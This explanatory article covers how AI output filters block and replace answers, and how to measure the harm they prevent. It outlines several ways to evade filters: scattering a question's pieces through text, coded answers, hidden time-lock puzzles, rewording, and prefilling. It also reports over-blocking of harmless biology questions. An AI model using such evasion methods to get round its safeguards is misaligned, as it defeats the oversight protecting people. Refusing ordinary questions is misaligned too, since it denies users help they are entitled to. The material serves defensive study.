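# Blocking and replacing harmful AI answers, and estimating how much harm this prevented

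## What happens when an AI system blocks an answer and replaces it?

An output filter is a program that scores an AI system's answers, while the system writes them or just afterwards, and can stop an answer from reaching the user. The answers come from a main model, typically a large language model. The filter is usually a second, smaller model called a classifier, which gives a verdict or a score on whether a text belongs to a category such as "helps with making a weapon". When the filter stops an answer, the user gets a replacement, such as a short notice, a second attempt at the same request, or an answer from a different model.

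*Beyond Training* (2026), a taxonomy of controls on AI systems in use, defines filters as controls that block or modify content that "violates documented policy", and describes those of four large providers. Amazon sells a filter whose harm categories and thresholds customers can set. Google offers adjustable thresholds for four categories, including hate speech and dangerous content. OpenAI runs a free checking service that developers can call before or after their own model runs. Anthropic runs its filter on its own servers, where customers can't see it.

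### One request, from question to delivery

Take a user who asks which household cleaning products give off poisonous gas when mixed, and why.

The system may check a request before the main model writes anything. According to Anthropic's help page *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5*, classifiers run on every request to Opus 5 and Opus 5.5. They check everything the model takes in, including search results and attached files, so content the user never typed can trigger one.

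If the request gets through, the main model starts writing. The draft is the text it has written when the filter acts, whether that is a complete answer or two sentences. The filter scores the draft and flags it as probably harmful if the score is above a set threshold. OpenAI's system card (safety documentation) for its GPT-5.6 models describes a two-step version for higher-risk uses. A classifier monitors the main model's activations, the numbers that model computes internally as it writes. If their pattern suggests that harmful content is coming, the system pauses the text on the user's screen while a separate check reviews the content. The system then either blocks the answer or lets the text continue.

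According to OpenAI's help page, the user sees a message that the request "requires additional safety checks", followed by either the rest of the answer or the words "This content can't be shown". OpenAI says such a notice does not by itself mean the company has found a violation of its rules.

When Anthropic's system blocks an answer, it often substitutes one from a less capable model, called a fallback model. For example, when a classifier on Opus 5.5 flags a toxicology request, the system runs the same request again on Opus 5 and labels the answer with the name of the model that wrote it. For some blocks, such as when a user tries to extract the model's hidden reasoning, the system stops without running the request again.

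Some systems stream their answers, showing text while the model is still writing, so users can see part of an answer before the filter has checked all of it. Microsoft's cloud service sends one segment after another until its filter detects something it should stop, so the user may already have seen the start of a blocked answer.

The system then keeps a record of what happened. *SAFESHIELD* (2026), a design for running small language models, handles each request through four decisions, the last of which is whether to release the finished response, and records each decision in a trace. Commercial records are used for billing as much as for safety. In *Classifier fallback and billing for Claude Fable 5*, Bricken, Murag and Grace (2026) show developers a log that lists every model that attempted a request and how much text each one produced. They warn that counting usage by the model requested,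 instead of the model that answered, gives wrong figures whenever a fallback has occurred. A few cases also get a further review. At OpenAI, accounts that reach certain risk thresholds may go to a deeper automated review and sometimes to a human reviewer.

### Refusal training, request screening and silent monitoring

Three other safeguards sit close to the output filter, and people easily credit one with the work of another.

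A developer can train the main model to decline a request by itself. OpenAI trains the GPT-5.6 models this way for biology, and keeps that training separate from the training of its classifiers so that the two are less likely to fail on the same requests. In OpenAI's tests on the most severe biological prompts, the largest of the three models, GPT-5.6 Sol, avoided giving an unsafe answer 94.3% of the time, compared with 95.8% for the older GPT-5.5. The filter is meant to catch the remaining few percent. SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on catastrophic biological risk, found in its *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* that without the outer safeguards, the model's answers occasionally included hazardous material such as an analysis of the pandemic potential of different viral mutations.

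Refusal training can also take the user into account. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes how GPT-6 Astra, the company's newest flagship, can refuse more readily when the company has marked a user as potentially high risk. All of this happens inside the main model, and the resulting refusal is a harmless draft that the filter should let pass. Such refusals are easy to confuse with the filter's blocks in the logs. Bricken and colleagues note that both come back under the stop reason "refusal", and that a developer must check another field to see which classifier, if any, was responsible. Counting refusals without checking that field would wrongly attribute some effects of training to the filter.

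Screening the request before the main model runs costs less than checking the answer, because a blocked request never reaches the model. But only a check on the output can catch inappropriate content produced from a harmless request. Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking guardrail models for safety, refusal, and latency* gives the example of an image generator that receives a harmless prompt and produces an inappropriate picture. Many products check both the request and the output. Microsoft lets customers place checks at four points, two of which concern the tools that an AI agent uses while producing its answer.

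Some monitoring blocks nothing. Microsoft offers some of its classifiers in an "annotate" mode, which reports suspect content but still delivers it, and a "filter" mode, which withholds it. A filter that records its flags without acting on them runs in shadow mode. Delayed checks fall between monitoring and blocking. OpenAI's *Research Preview of gpt-oss-safeguard* says that the company sometimes runs its slower safety model alongside the conversation to avoid keeping the user waiting, and can intervene later.

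### Counting right and wrong verdicts

Suppose a filter scores 10,000 drafts in a day and, though this never happens in practice, somebody knows for certain which ones are harmful. The counts below are invented.

| | Harmful drafts | Harmless drafts | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 90 | 198 | 288 |
| Not flagged | 10 | 9,702 | 9,712 |
| Total | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 |

Prevalence is the share of all drafts that are harmful, here 100 of 10,000, or 1%. Recall is the share of harmful drafts that the filter flags, here 90 of 100, or 90%. The other 10 are misses, which the user receives. The false-positive rate is the share of harmless drafts that the filter flags, here 198 of 9,900, or 2%. Precision is the share of flagged drafts that are harmful, here 90 of 288, or about 31%.

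Artificial Analysis, which benchmarks AI models, reports the share of safe content that a filter doesn't block (98% in the table) as "specificity" and calls blocking safe content "over-refusal."

More than two thirds of the filter's flags fall on harmless drafts, despite its false-positive rate of 2%, because harmless drafts are so numerous that 2% of them outnumber 90% of the harmful ones. If only 10 of the 10,000 drafts were harmful, a filter with the same recall and false-positive rate would flag 9 of them along with about 200 harmless ones, and its precision would drop to roughly 4%. Precision is higher on test sets, where harmful prompts make up a larger share. XSTest, one of the sets that Artificial Analysis used, consists of 200 unsafe and 250 safe prompts. With the same rates, the filter would flag 180 of the unsafe prompts and 5 of the safe ones, a precision of 97%. So nobody can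 apply a precision figure from a test to live traffic without knowing the share of harmful content in both.

### The policy behind the word "harmful"

The table depends on someone having sorted the drafts into harmful and harmless. People do this using written rules, which differ. Artificial Analysis compared filters and published the instructions it gave each one. One set, which NVIDIA wrote for its own model, lists 23 categories of unsafe content, including profanity, copyright and "unauthorized advice". Another, which Artificial Analysis wrote itself, lists nine kinds of harm and treats everything else as safe. An answer full of swear words is unsafe under NVIDIA's list but safe under Artificial Analysis's. In Slack, administrators can choose the rules from a menu. The "Maximum" setting is meant to block the profiling of individual employees by performance, while "Default" covers hate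 speech, violent language and similar content but doesn't mention profiling.

Suppose the draft answer about household chemicals names the products and explains the reaction that releases the gas. A student revising for a chemistry exam needs this information, as does a parent deciding what to keep under the sink, but a poisoner could also use it. Artificial Analysis wrote a policy for users' messages that exempts sensitive topics raised for education or prevention "without seeking to enable harm". If the same rule were applied to answers, the student's purpose would count. A judge is a person or model that decides whether an answer was harmful. *Jev-as-a-Reward* (2026), which tests AI judges for use in training, has them decide whether the response contains content that "meaningfully helps cause harm to people, property, or society". They must consider the answer alone, so the student and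 the poisoner would get the same verdict on the same text. That verdict is harder to predict because it depends on how the judge interprets "meaningfully", but a draft that gave quantities would be more likely to be judged harmful than one that gave a warning.

The same ambiguity has much higher stakes in biology. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) gives the example of captopril, a drug for high blood pressure, whose developers isolated the components of snake venom that make human blood pressure crash. Such research is "dual-use", meaning it is useful for both medicine and weapons. Anthropic lists what its classifier should block in a set of rules it calls a constitution. The rules cover dual-use research and, as a safety margin, some questions that are very likely harmless. When Anthropic launched Fable 5 in June 2026, it deliberately blocked almost all biology.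 Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* reports that the question "What is protein?" triggered a switch to the weaker model. Weeks later, users were still posting screenshots of flagged school questions, as NDTV Profit's *Claude Fable 5 AI Model Refuses To Explain Caterpillar Metamorphosis Into Butterfly* (2026) reported.

Whether a flag counts as a false positive depends on whether it is judged by harm or by the classifier's policy. Anthropic counts a flag on "What is protein?" as a false positive because the question is harmless. But the classifier was doing what its makers wanted, which was to send nearly all biology questions to the weaker model. The same flags give very different false-positive rates under these two standards, so an error rate is nearly meaningless without the policy behind it.

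### Blocks and averted harm

The operator can count blocks with one database query. In the invented example, the log would contain 288 flags and 9,712 deliveries, which are the table's row totals. The log would not show how each total splits between the columns, so the operator needs judges to review the drafts.

Suppose judges review the 288 flagged drafts and correctly identify 90 as harmful. That count doesn't measure how much harm the filter prevented. One harmful draft might have gone to someone who meant to poison a relative, and another to a student who would have skimmed it and closed the window. The filter blocked both, so no one can observe what these readers would have done. The prevented harm, roughly the harm expected without the filter minus the harm that occurs with it, can only be inferred.

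The Alan Turing Institute's *Safety Guardrails* lists detailed logs of blocked content as one kind of evidence about how effective a filter is. On their own, the logs mainly show how often the filter blocked something. In August 2026 Anthropic rewrote the rules for Fable 5's biology classifier, retrained it, and reported that biology-related fallbacks fell by about 85% in its tests. Anthropic says the new classifier still generally fires on harmful and dual-use material, and that the blocks that disappeared had mostly hit harmless questions. If that is right, the filter prevents almost as much harm as before, and counting every block as a prevented harm would wrongly suggest an 85% drop.

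Sometimes the system blocks a request before the model has written anything, so there is no draft to judge. In a sample log from Bricken and colleagues, Fable 5's attempt shows 408 tokens (word fragments) of input and zero of output, followed by a full answer from the fallback model. A reviewer can read the request but can only guess what Fable 5 would have written, and it might have declined without any filter.

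## How does the filter decide, and when does it step in?

A classifier can score only the text it is given. Designers decide whether that is the request, the answer or both, and whether it scores the answer as it is being written or only once it is complete. These decisions affect what it can catch, what it costs to run, and how much of the answer has been written when it steps in.

### Request, answer or both

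A request classifier takes little compute and acts before the main model drafts an answer, but it has to predict from the question what the answer would contain. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes "reconstruction attacks", in which someone scatters the pieces of a forbidden question through a long, harmless-looking text and has the main model reassemble them.

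An answer classifier reads the main model's answer but not the question. Cunningham and colleagues at Anthropic found that attackers could get the main model to answer in a kind of code, for instance by giving dangerous chemicals the names of harmless things. These answers looked innocent to a classifier that had not read the question.

An exchange classifier reads the request and the answer together. If a user lists some cleaning products and asks which of them give off poisonous gas, the AI might answer "the second and fourth on your list." An exchange classifier can connect that answer to the question and the list, which a classifier that reads only the answer never sees. In Anthropic's version, a larger model had to read every answer, so the exchange classifier used about 50% more compute than separate classifiers for requests and answers.

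Disguises also have a drawback for the attacker, because the main model has to work through them and answers less accurately. Cunningham and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4 a set of difficult science questions, and it got 74.2% right. Its score fell to 49% under one disguise and 32.3% under another. The gap between the two disguises worried the team because it suggests that attackers could find others that reduce accuracy less.

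### Checking a finished answer, or one still growing

A filter that waits for the complete answer has the most context and needs to run only once. But *From Judgment to Interference* (Li, Sheng and colleagues, 2025) points out that the system must then either make the user wait for the check or show the answer immediately and withdraw it later. Withdrawal may come too late. *NExT-Guard* (2026) argues that a single unsafe token in a streamed answer can be enough to expose harmful information.

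A streaming filter scores the draft repeatedly while the main model writes. It can stop a harmful answer early, but it has to judge the draft without knowing how it will continue. An answer that opens by naming two cleaning products may go on to warn against mixing them or to explain how to mix them. *FreoStream* (2026) traces two failures to this missing context. Such filters block sensitive but harmless text, and they do worse against jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get round a model's safeguards.

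Repeated checks also raise the chance of a false alarm, because one flag is enough to stop the answer. If each check wrongly flagged a harmless draft 0.5% of the time and the errors were independent, a filter that checked 16 times would stop 7.7% of harmless answers. Errors on the same answer tend to coincide, so the real figure would probably be between 0.5% and 7.7%.

Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SentGuard*, tested a compromise in which the filter checks once per sentence. Their system holds each new sentence in a buffer until the filter passes it. The main model writes the next sentence during the check, so most of the checking adds no delay. The team simulated answers of about 160 tokens, split into 16 pieces that each took 36 milliseconds to check. Pausing the main model for every check added 576 milliseconds to an answer. Overlapping the checks with the writing added only 36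 milliseconds, as long as the model wrote no faster than 160 tokens per second.

Averaged over five test sets, the filter caught 90.5% of unsafe answers within their first two sentences. It also wrongly flagged 7.41% of safe answers at some point, ranging from about 4.5% to 15.2% across the test sets. Filters built for finished answers can do much worse on unfinished ones. On the team's own test set, Meta's Llama Guard 3 scored 91.8 out of 100 for complete answers on F1, which combines precision and recall. When it checked the same kind of material sentence by sentence, it wrongly flagged 59.4% of the safe answers.

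That test set suits SentGuard, because the team trained it on the same kind of data. The gap was smaller elsewhere. On BeaverTails, a public test set, SentGuard caught 83.5% of the unsafe answers within two sentences and Llama Guard 4 caught 56%, but Llama Guard 4 raised slightly fewer false alarms (6.4% against 7.9%).

SentGuard typically flagged unsafe answers after processing between 5% and 27% of the text, depending on the test set. Li and colleagues' streaming filter needed the first 18% on average. A blocked draft may therefore be only a few sentences long, which makes it harder to review later.

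### A cheap check on everything, a costly one on suspects

Running a large classifier over every answer takes a lot of computation. Lin, Wu and colleagues (2026) found in *PGuard* that using a second large model as a guard could raise the total to as much as 2.7 times that of the main model alone. A cascade reduces this by having a classifier that uses little computation check everything and pass only suspicious cases to one that uses more. OpenAI's two-step check for its GPT-5.6 models works this way. Google DeepMind uses a similar system for Gemini, which sends less than 10% of traffic to the second stage, according to Lin and colleagues.

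The first stage of a cascade can be oversensitive because the second stage checks the answers it flags before they are blocked, but harmful answers that the first stage misses never reach the second. In an Alibaba project, Lin and colleagues measured this with their own cascade. On answers to jailbreak prompts, the second check raised precision from 95% to 100%, but recall stayed at 86.4%. On ordinary, harmless requests, the first stage flagged 0.215% of the answers, and the second stage cleared about three quarters of those.

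One first stage that needs very little computation is a probe, a small classifier that reads the main model's activations instead of its text. The main model already computes these numbers, and they depend on the whole conversation so far, so no second model has to process the text. The simplest kind, a linear probe, multiplies each activation by a learned weight, adds up the results and converts the sum into a probability of harm. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a linear probe on an open model with 27 billion parameters needs about 377,000 operations per token. A separate classifier with 4 billion parameters needs about 8 billion operations per token, roughly 20,000 times as many.

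A probe can score a draft at every token, so it can act when the draft is still very short. PGuard uses probes somewhat more complex than a linear one. Of the unsafe answers it detected, it flagged 86.3% within the first tenth of their length. PGuard slowed the output of a 122-billion-parameter model by 0.8% to 2.3%.

Developers have to train a new probe for each main model, even within one model family. Lin and colleagues warn that the probe could miss an attack that leaves no clear trace in the activations, and they suggest elaborate role play might do this. They tested PGuard on fixed collections of jailbreaks, so the results don't show how well it would work against attackers who change their approach after each failure.

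### Where to set the threshold

Each of these designs produces a score, and someone has to choose the threshold at which the system acts. The table shows results at three thresholds for the invented filter from the previous section, with 100 harmful drafts among 10,000. The middle row repeats the earlier figures, and the figures in the other two rows are also invented.

| Threshold | Misses | Harmless drafts flagged | Recall | False-positive rate | Precision |
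|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 3 | 594 | 97% | 6% | 14% |
| 0.5 | 10 | 198 | 90% | 2% | 31% |
| 0.8 | 30 | 20 | 70% | 0.2% | 78% |

Lowering the threshold from 0.8 to 0.5 catches 20 more harmful drafts and blocks 178 more harmless ones, about nine for each harmful draft caught. Lowering it further to 0.3 catches only seven more harmful drafts and blocks 57 more harmless ones for each of those seven. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how much harm a missed draft could do. It wouldn't be for swear words, but it might be for nerve agents. Understanding AI gives a similar explanation for the strictness of Claude Fable 5's filters. Without safeguards, the model has the same hacking abilities as Claude Mythos, which Anthropic had decided in April 2026 not to release to the general public.

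One system can have many thresholds. PGuard has 29 categories of harm, with separate thresholds for requests and answers, which the team chose using examples kept out of training. One version flags an answer for helping to damage network hardware at a probability of 18%, but for drug crime only at 96%. Li and colleagues give the operator a second control, the number of tokens the filter must judge harmful before it stops an answer. If that number is one, the filter misses little but raises many false alarms. A higher number reduces false alarms but lets more harmful text through before the filter acts.

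A developer can also choose thresholds by first deciding how many false alarms it will accept. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) tried many combinations of thresholds for their request and answer classifiers. They kept the combination that caught the most jailbreaks while staying within three limits on false alarms. The tightest limit allowed the false alarm rate to rise by at most 0.5 percentage points on a public collection of real multi-turn conversations.

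### Constitutional Classifiers, 2025

Sharma and colleagues built their system at Anthropic and named it after its constitution, the rules for what to block and allow. A language model generated training examples from these rules, and the team made more by translating and paraphrasing them and applying known jailbreak techniques. They trained two classifiers on these examples. One checked the request, and the other checked the answer token by token, estimating from the text so far whether the complete answer would be harmful. The system stopped the answer as soon as the second classifier's score passed the threshold.

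The team then invited 405 people to attack a prototype, and about 183 actively took part. They had to find a universal jailbreak, a single method that would extract detailed answers to all ten forbidden questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Rewards went up to $15,000. The participants spent an estimated 4,720 hours trying (90% confidence interval 3,242 to 7,417). None of their 113 reports contained answers to all ten questions with even half the detail an unguarded model gives.

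One reported attempt seemed to succeed, but the team found that it had exploited a bug that let the system deliver up to 128 more tokens after the classifier had correctly flagged an answer. The more successful of the genuine attempts mostly relied on rewording questions to seem harmless, or on eliciting very long answers that earned points from the automatic grader because they contained so much text.

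This prototype refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude.ai, far too much for a product. A later version, which covered chemical weapons, raised the refusal rate by only 0.38 percentage points in a sample of 5,000 conversations and required 23.7% more computation. In automated tests, the model blocked over 95% of jailbreak attempts with these classifiers, compared with 14% without them. But the human attackers spent their thousands of hours on the prototype and never tested the later version, so quoting those hours together with the low refusal rate makes the result look better than it was.

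### Constitutional Classifiers++

Cunningham and colleagues published the successor in January 2026. They built it in steps and tested each step with human attackers. First they replaced the separate request and answer classifiers with an exchange classifier. Then they built a cascade of two exchange classifiers, which reduced computation by a factor of 5.4, although a more efficient second-stage classifier alone accounted for a factor of three. Finally they put a linear probe in the first stage.

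The finished system guards Claude Sonnet 4.5. The probe scores every exchange while the model writes, and the system averages its scores over recent tokens so that one odd token can't cause a flag. When the average passes a threshold, which happened in about 5.5% of traffic, a classifier built from the smaller model Claude Haiku 4.5 reads the exchange. The system then combines the two raw scores, before converting them into a probability:

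final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score

The filter still uses the probe's output in its final decision because the probe and the classifier tend to make different mistakes, so combining them works better than using either one alone.

Training the probe raised a problem common to all streaming filters. Each training example had one label for the whole exchange, but a harmful answer may begin with several harmless sentences. A simple training method would teach the probe to flag those sentences too. The team instead weighted the training so that it barely penalized the probe for rating a harmless opening as harmless, but heavily penalized confident false alarms.

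The team compared four systems. A "serious vulnerability" here is an attack that got answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions, each with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give.

| System | Computing cost (first row = 100) | Serious vulnerabilities found | Refusals in live traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Request and answer classifiers | 100 | 13 in 695,000 queries | 0.073% |
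| Exchange classifier | 150 | 2 in 226,000 queries | 0.038% |
| Cascade of two classifiers | 27.8 | 5 in 569,000 queries | 0.036% |
| Cascade with probe | 3.5 | 1 in 198,000 queries | 0.050% |

The paper's headline figure, a 40-fold cut in compute, compares the last system with the exchange classifier, which uses the most compute of the four. Compared with the older pair of classifiers, the cut is about 29-fold.

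During a month in shadow mode that began on December 1, 2025, the system would have refused 0.05% of exchanges, or one in 2,000. Cunningham and colleagues compare this with 0.38% the year before, but that number came from different classifiers and a small sample. In their table, the older design refuses 0.073%, and the two intermediate systems refuse less than the final one. Even if every flag had been wrong, the filter would have stopped only about 0.05% of harmless exchanges. The rate doesn't measure how many harmful exchanges the filter missed.

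The evidence about misses comes from adversarial testing. Attackers spent an estimated 1,736 hours and made about 198,000 attempts on the final system. They found one serious vulnerability, which took 30 hours to find, and nobody got all eight questions answered with at least half the detail of an unguarded model. These results are good evidence that breaking the system takes time and skill.

Finding only one serious vulnerability in 198,000 queries is weaker evidence that this system is more robust than the others. At the older design's rate, that many queries would have turned up about four, and at the plain cascade's rate about two. The difference between one and two could easily be luck. The team also replaced four of the eight questions and raised the rewards before testing the two cascades, so the older design was tested under different conditions.

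The result also depends on who is attacking. Participants in the reward programme found no universal jailbreak that got full detail from the cascade without a probe. Expert attackers outside the programme then found universal jailbreaks, using automated tools and a lot of effort. Because attackers choose their queries to get through, one success in 198,000 attempts can't be turned into a recall figure for ordinary traffic.

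### A proof that some filters must fail

Testing a filter can show only that the testers didn't find a way past it. Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025) prove in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* that, for some models, any fast filter on requests can be bypassed.

Their main proof assumes that time-lock puzzles exist. These are locked messages that anyone can make quickly but that take a long computation to open. Opening one proposed version requires squaring a number repeatedly, each time keeping only the remainder after dividing by the product of two large primes. Each step needs the result of the one before, so extra computers don't help. The theorem assumes there is no shortcut, as cryptographers believe.

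When harmless requests can be worded in many ways, an attacker can choose the wording so that the choices encode a puzzle, much as a poet can spell out a name in the first letters of the lines. The puzzle contains a harmful instruction. The main model has enough computing time to decode the puzzle, solve it and follow the instruction. A much faster filter doesn't have time to solve the puzzle, so it can't tell the request from a harmless one. The theorem is that for any source of harmless requests with many possible wordings, there is an attacker and a language model for which every request filter significantly faster than the model fails in this way.

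A second theorem is about filtering answers. For every language model, there is another of similar speed whose answers are harmful by some standard. No efficient filter can tell these answers from the first model's, even if the filter can run for longer than the model.

Both theorems show that such models exist, but not that the models people use are among them. The first theorem needs a model that decodes hidden puzzles and follows the instructions in them, and Ball and colleagues concede that this behaviour may be contrived. If the model answers a hidden request with plain instructions for making a weapon, an answer classifier can still read them.

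The second theorem relies on a standard of harm that neither the model nor the filter has access to. Ball and colleagues acknowledge that output filters are trivial to build where harm is easy to recognise. Their example of a hard case is a complex business plan that saves money by subtly recommending the exclusion of certain clients. Neither theorem establishes how often an ordinary filter misses an ordinary harmful draft, and both are consistent with a filter that catches 90% of harmful drafts in real traffic.

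Ball and colleagues respond to the objection that their scenario is contrived by citing a theft from 2016, when thieves stole over $60 million through a flaw in programs on the Ethereum blockchain. That flaw had once looked purely theoretical. The researchers' result also matters for design because it concerns filters that can't access the main model's internals. A probe reads the main model's activations after that model has done the computation needed to solve the puzzle. The theorem therefore doesn't rule out that a probe could catch the hidden instruction, but it doesn't guarantee that one would.

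## What does the user get instead, and is it safer?

When a filter stops a draft, the operator has to decide what to send instead. Suppose the filter has flagged a draft answer to the question about household cleaning products, and the draft includes quantities.

The simplest replacement is a fixed refusal, a short notice that the system can't show the answer. It appears almost at once, and because it was written in advance, it can't repeat anything harmful from the draft. But it doesn't help the parent who wanted to know what to keep apart under the sink. In the earlier invented example, more than two thirds of the refusals would go to people who should have had an answer.

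The system can also discard the draft and have the same model write another. A language model's output is partly random, so the second draft may contain only a warning where the first gave quantities. Retrying often gives the user a useful answer, but the user has to wait longer, and the new draft may be harmful and still get past the filter.

Adding a safety instruction to the second attempt makes a safer answer more likely. For example, the system could tell the model to name the dangerous combinations of cleaning products but leave out the amounts. This takes no longer than an ordinary second attempt, but the model may refuse to discuss cleaning products at all.

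Editing keeps most of the first draft. A second model or a simple rule might, for example, cut the quantities and leave the warning. This works well when the harmful content is in one sentence, but badly when it is spread throughout the text or when a reader can work out the missing part from the rest. Editing also requires identifying which words made the draft harmful, and a single score for the whole draft doesn't show this. If the answer is streamed, the user may have read those words before they are cut.

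A fallback model gives the user a complete answer from a different system, after a somewhat longer wait. A less capable model is not necessarily safer, because it may have less information about poisons but be more likely to answer questions about them. The case for a fallback is strongest when the danger comes from the original model's unusual skill. If anyone can put the same question to the weaker model directly, passing it a flagged request gives an attacker nothing new.

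### How trying again lets harm through

Three numbers determine the risk of regeneration. Let p be the probability that a draft for this request is harmful, r the filter's recall, and f its false-positive rate. The filter flags a draft either because the draft is harmful and the filter catches it, or because the draft is harmless and the filter makes a mistake. The probability of a flag is therefore

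q = pr + (1 − p)f

The user receives a harmful draft when the filter misses one, which has probability p(1 − r). If the system refuses after every flag, that is the whole risk. If it regenerates once and then refuses, it writes a second draft only after a flag, so the second draft adds q times the same risk:

p(1 − r) + q × p(1 − r) = p(1 − r)(1 + q)

A system that keeps regenerating until a draft passes adds q² times the risk for the third draft, q³ for the fourth, and so on. The sum of that series is

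p(1 − r)(1 + q + q² + …) = p(1 − r) / (1 − q)

The table uses the invented filter from earlier, which has 90% recall and a 2% false-positive rate. The last three columns give the probability that the user ends up with a harmful answer.

| Harmful drafts (p) | Flagged drafts (q) | Refuse after a flag | Regenerate once, then refuse | Regenerate until a draft passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 19.6% | 2.0% | 2.4% | 2.5% |
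| 90% | 81.2% | 9.0% | 16.3% | 47.9% |

In the first row, unlimited regeneration seems worthwhile. It raises the chance of a harmless answer from 78.4% to 97.5%, and the risk of a harmful one by half a percentage point. In the second row, it raises the chance of a harmless answer from 9.8% to 52.1%, but nearly half of all users now receive a harmful one, and users wait for an average of 5.3 drafts. Having no filter would still be worse, since 90% of users would then receive a harmful answer.

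An average value of p can hide this danger. In the earlier example, 100 of 10,000 drafts are harmful. If every request has the same 1% chance of producing a harmful draft, unlimited regeneration raises the number of harmful answers from 10 to about 10.3. But if 100 requests always produce harmful drafts and the other 9,900 never do, the system would keep rewriting each of those 100 answers until the filter missed a harmful draft, so all 100 users would get a harmful answer instead of 10. Real traffic probably lies between these extremes, but a flag is a sign that the request is one of the risky ones.

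The formulas also assume that attempts are independent, so p stays the same for every attempt and a correct verdict on one draft doesn't help predict the next. But filters tend to have blind spots, which means their misses are correlated. Suppose, as an extreme case, that p is 90% and the filter catches every harmful draft for nine requests in ten and none for the tenth. Its overall recall is still 90%, and refusing after a flag still lets through 9%. Unlimited regeneration now lets through only 9.02%, because nearly all the misses happen on the first draft. Correlated misses therefore make regeneration less dangerous than it appears in the table.

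Correlated false alarms make a second answer less useful. If the filter flags a harmless biology question because of its subject, it will probably flag the second answer too. Anthropic warns in its developer guide, *Refusals and fallback*, that sending a refused request to the same model again usually leads to another refusal.

A user who gets a refusal can also regenerate the answer by asking again, and an attacker can reword the question each time. The 9% in the table is the risk from one request, so after a refusal the risk stays at 9% only if the user doesn't try again. Anthropic now charges for some requests that it refuses before writing anything, including those its classifiers flag for biology, to disrupt large-scale attempts to get around its safeguards. These refusals were free when Fable 5 came out in June 2026.

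For the other replacements, the total risk is likewise p(1 − r) + qL, where L is the probability that the replacement is harmful and reaches the user. L is zero for a fixed refusal. Suppose p is 90%, and a safety instruction lowers the chance of a harmful second draft to 30%. If the same filter checks both drafts, the total risk is 11.4%, compared with 16.3% for an ordinary second attempt. Using a fallback model that gives harmful answers 30% of the time would also result in a total risk of 11.4% if the filter checked its answers, but 33.4% if nothing checked them. To work out how much harm the filter prevented, an operator has to subtract these harmful replacements.

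### Choosing the least risky of many drafts

Another way to use extra drafts is to write several and deliver the one that looks safest. Dutt, Mao and Chattopadhyay at Nanyang Technological University studied this approach in *On the Limits of Support-Preserving Alignment and Bounded Filtering* (July 2026), limiting filters to 1, 4, 16 or 64 calls to the main model per prompt. The prompts came from a public collection of unsafe requests and from cybersecurity questions framed innocently, for example as requests for course material.

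They compared three main kinds of filter. The first gave each draft a risk score based on keywords and chose the draft with the lowest score. The second also used the draft's length and signs of confidence. The third used part of its budget to estimate what scores were normal for the prompt, then accepted a draft that scored below a threshold. The table shows results for the first kind, which usually did best.

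| Main model | 1 call | 16 calls | 64 calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3.2 (3 billion parameters) | 42% harmful | 28% | 26% |
| Nemotron-Super (70 billion) | 31% | 18% | 15% |
| Nemotron-3-Super (120 billion) | 24% | 12% | 9% |

More drafts reduced harm here but increased it in the formulas above, because the two systems choose drafts differently. The formulas assume that the system delivers the first draft to pass the filter, so each new attempt is another chance for the filter to miss a harmful draft. Here the system compares 16 drafts and delivers the one with the best score, so it needs only one good draft among them, provided the scores can identify it.

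Dutt and colleagues call the remaining harm a "harm floor" because the rate levelled off above zero for every model and filter they tried. They also give a theoretical argument that some harm must remain when a filter can make only a limited number of calls to a model that sometimes produces harmful text. That argument makes sense for a filter that has to deliver one of the model's drafts, since all of them may be harmful. It doesn't apply to a filter that can send a fixed refusal. Such a filter could reduce harmful answers to zero by blocking everything, so it is more useful to measure how many good answers it would have to block.

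With a floor this high, either some prompts nearly always led to answers that counted as harmful, or the filters couldn't identify the safe drafts. Bad luck can't explain it. If every draft had an independent 90% chance of being harmful, all 64 would be harmful only about 0.1% of the time, so a perfect filter would almost always have a safe one to choose. The rates also may not have reached their floor, since the rate for the largest model in the table fell by another quarter between 16 and 64 calls.

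The scoring is the study's biggest weakness. Dutt and colleagues used keywords both to choose the drafts and to decide afterwards whether the chosen draft was harmful. Their rule looked for signs of compliance, such as step-by-step instructions and hacking terms, and for phrases typical of refusals. Such a rule could label a numbered guide to securing a company's network as harmful, or label a fluent description of an attack as safe because it avoided the usual words. No human judges checked the labels, and Dutt and colleagues warn against treating the rates as definitive lower bounds. The study gives reasonable evidence that extra drafts bring diminishing returns, but its percentages don't measure how often users would have come to harm.

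In a smaller experiment in the same study, the team sent a few adversarial prompts to five well-known models from 2025, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5. They tested each model on its own, with a safety instruction, and with both an instruction and a keyword filter. All five had a harmful rate above zero even in their best condition. With so few prompts and the same crude scoring, the experiment can't show how much an instruction helps.

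### What stays in the conversation

A language model doesn't store earlier turns, so the application sends it the conversation so far with each new message. This text is the model's context. After a block, somebody has to decide whether the question that triggered it stays in the context.

Anthropic's *Handle streaming refusals* tells developers to remove or rephrase the turn that triggered the refusal, or to clear the whole history. If they leave the turn in, the refusals continue even after the user changes the subject. Clearing the history also deletes the harmless part of the conversation. If developers remove only the blocked turn, a classifier that reads the context can no longer take into account what the user just tried.

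A fallback model avoids this problem by answering the turn. If the answer was not being streamed, Anthropic's system drops the blocked draft and the fallback model starts over. If it was, the text already on the user's screen stays there and the fallback model continues from it. A streamed answer can therefore begin with the flagged model's text and end with the fallback model's, so it would be wrong to count the flagged draft as fully withheld.

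Bricken and colleagues mention that developers can't normally give Opus 4.8 a half-written answer to continue, but that Anthropic makes an exception for these cases. The exception calls for some care, because starting a model's answer for it is a well-known jailbreak technique, and here the opening comes from a draft that a classifier has just flagged. The fallback model can also decline. Developers can name up to three fallback models, which the system tries in order, and if all of them decline, the user gets the last one's refusal.

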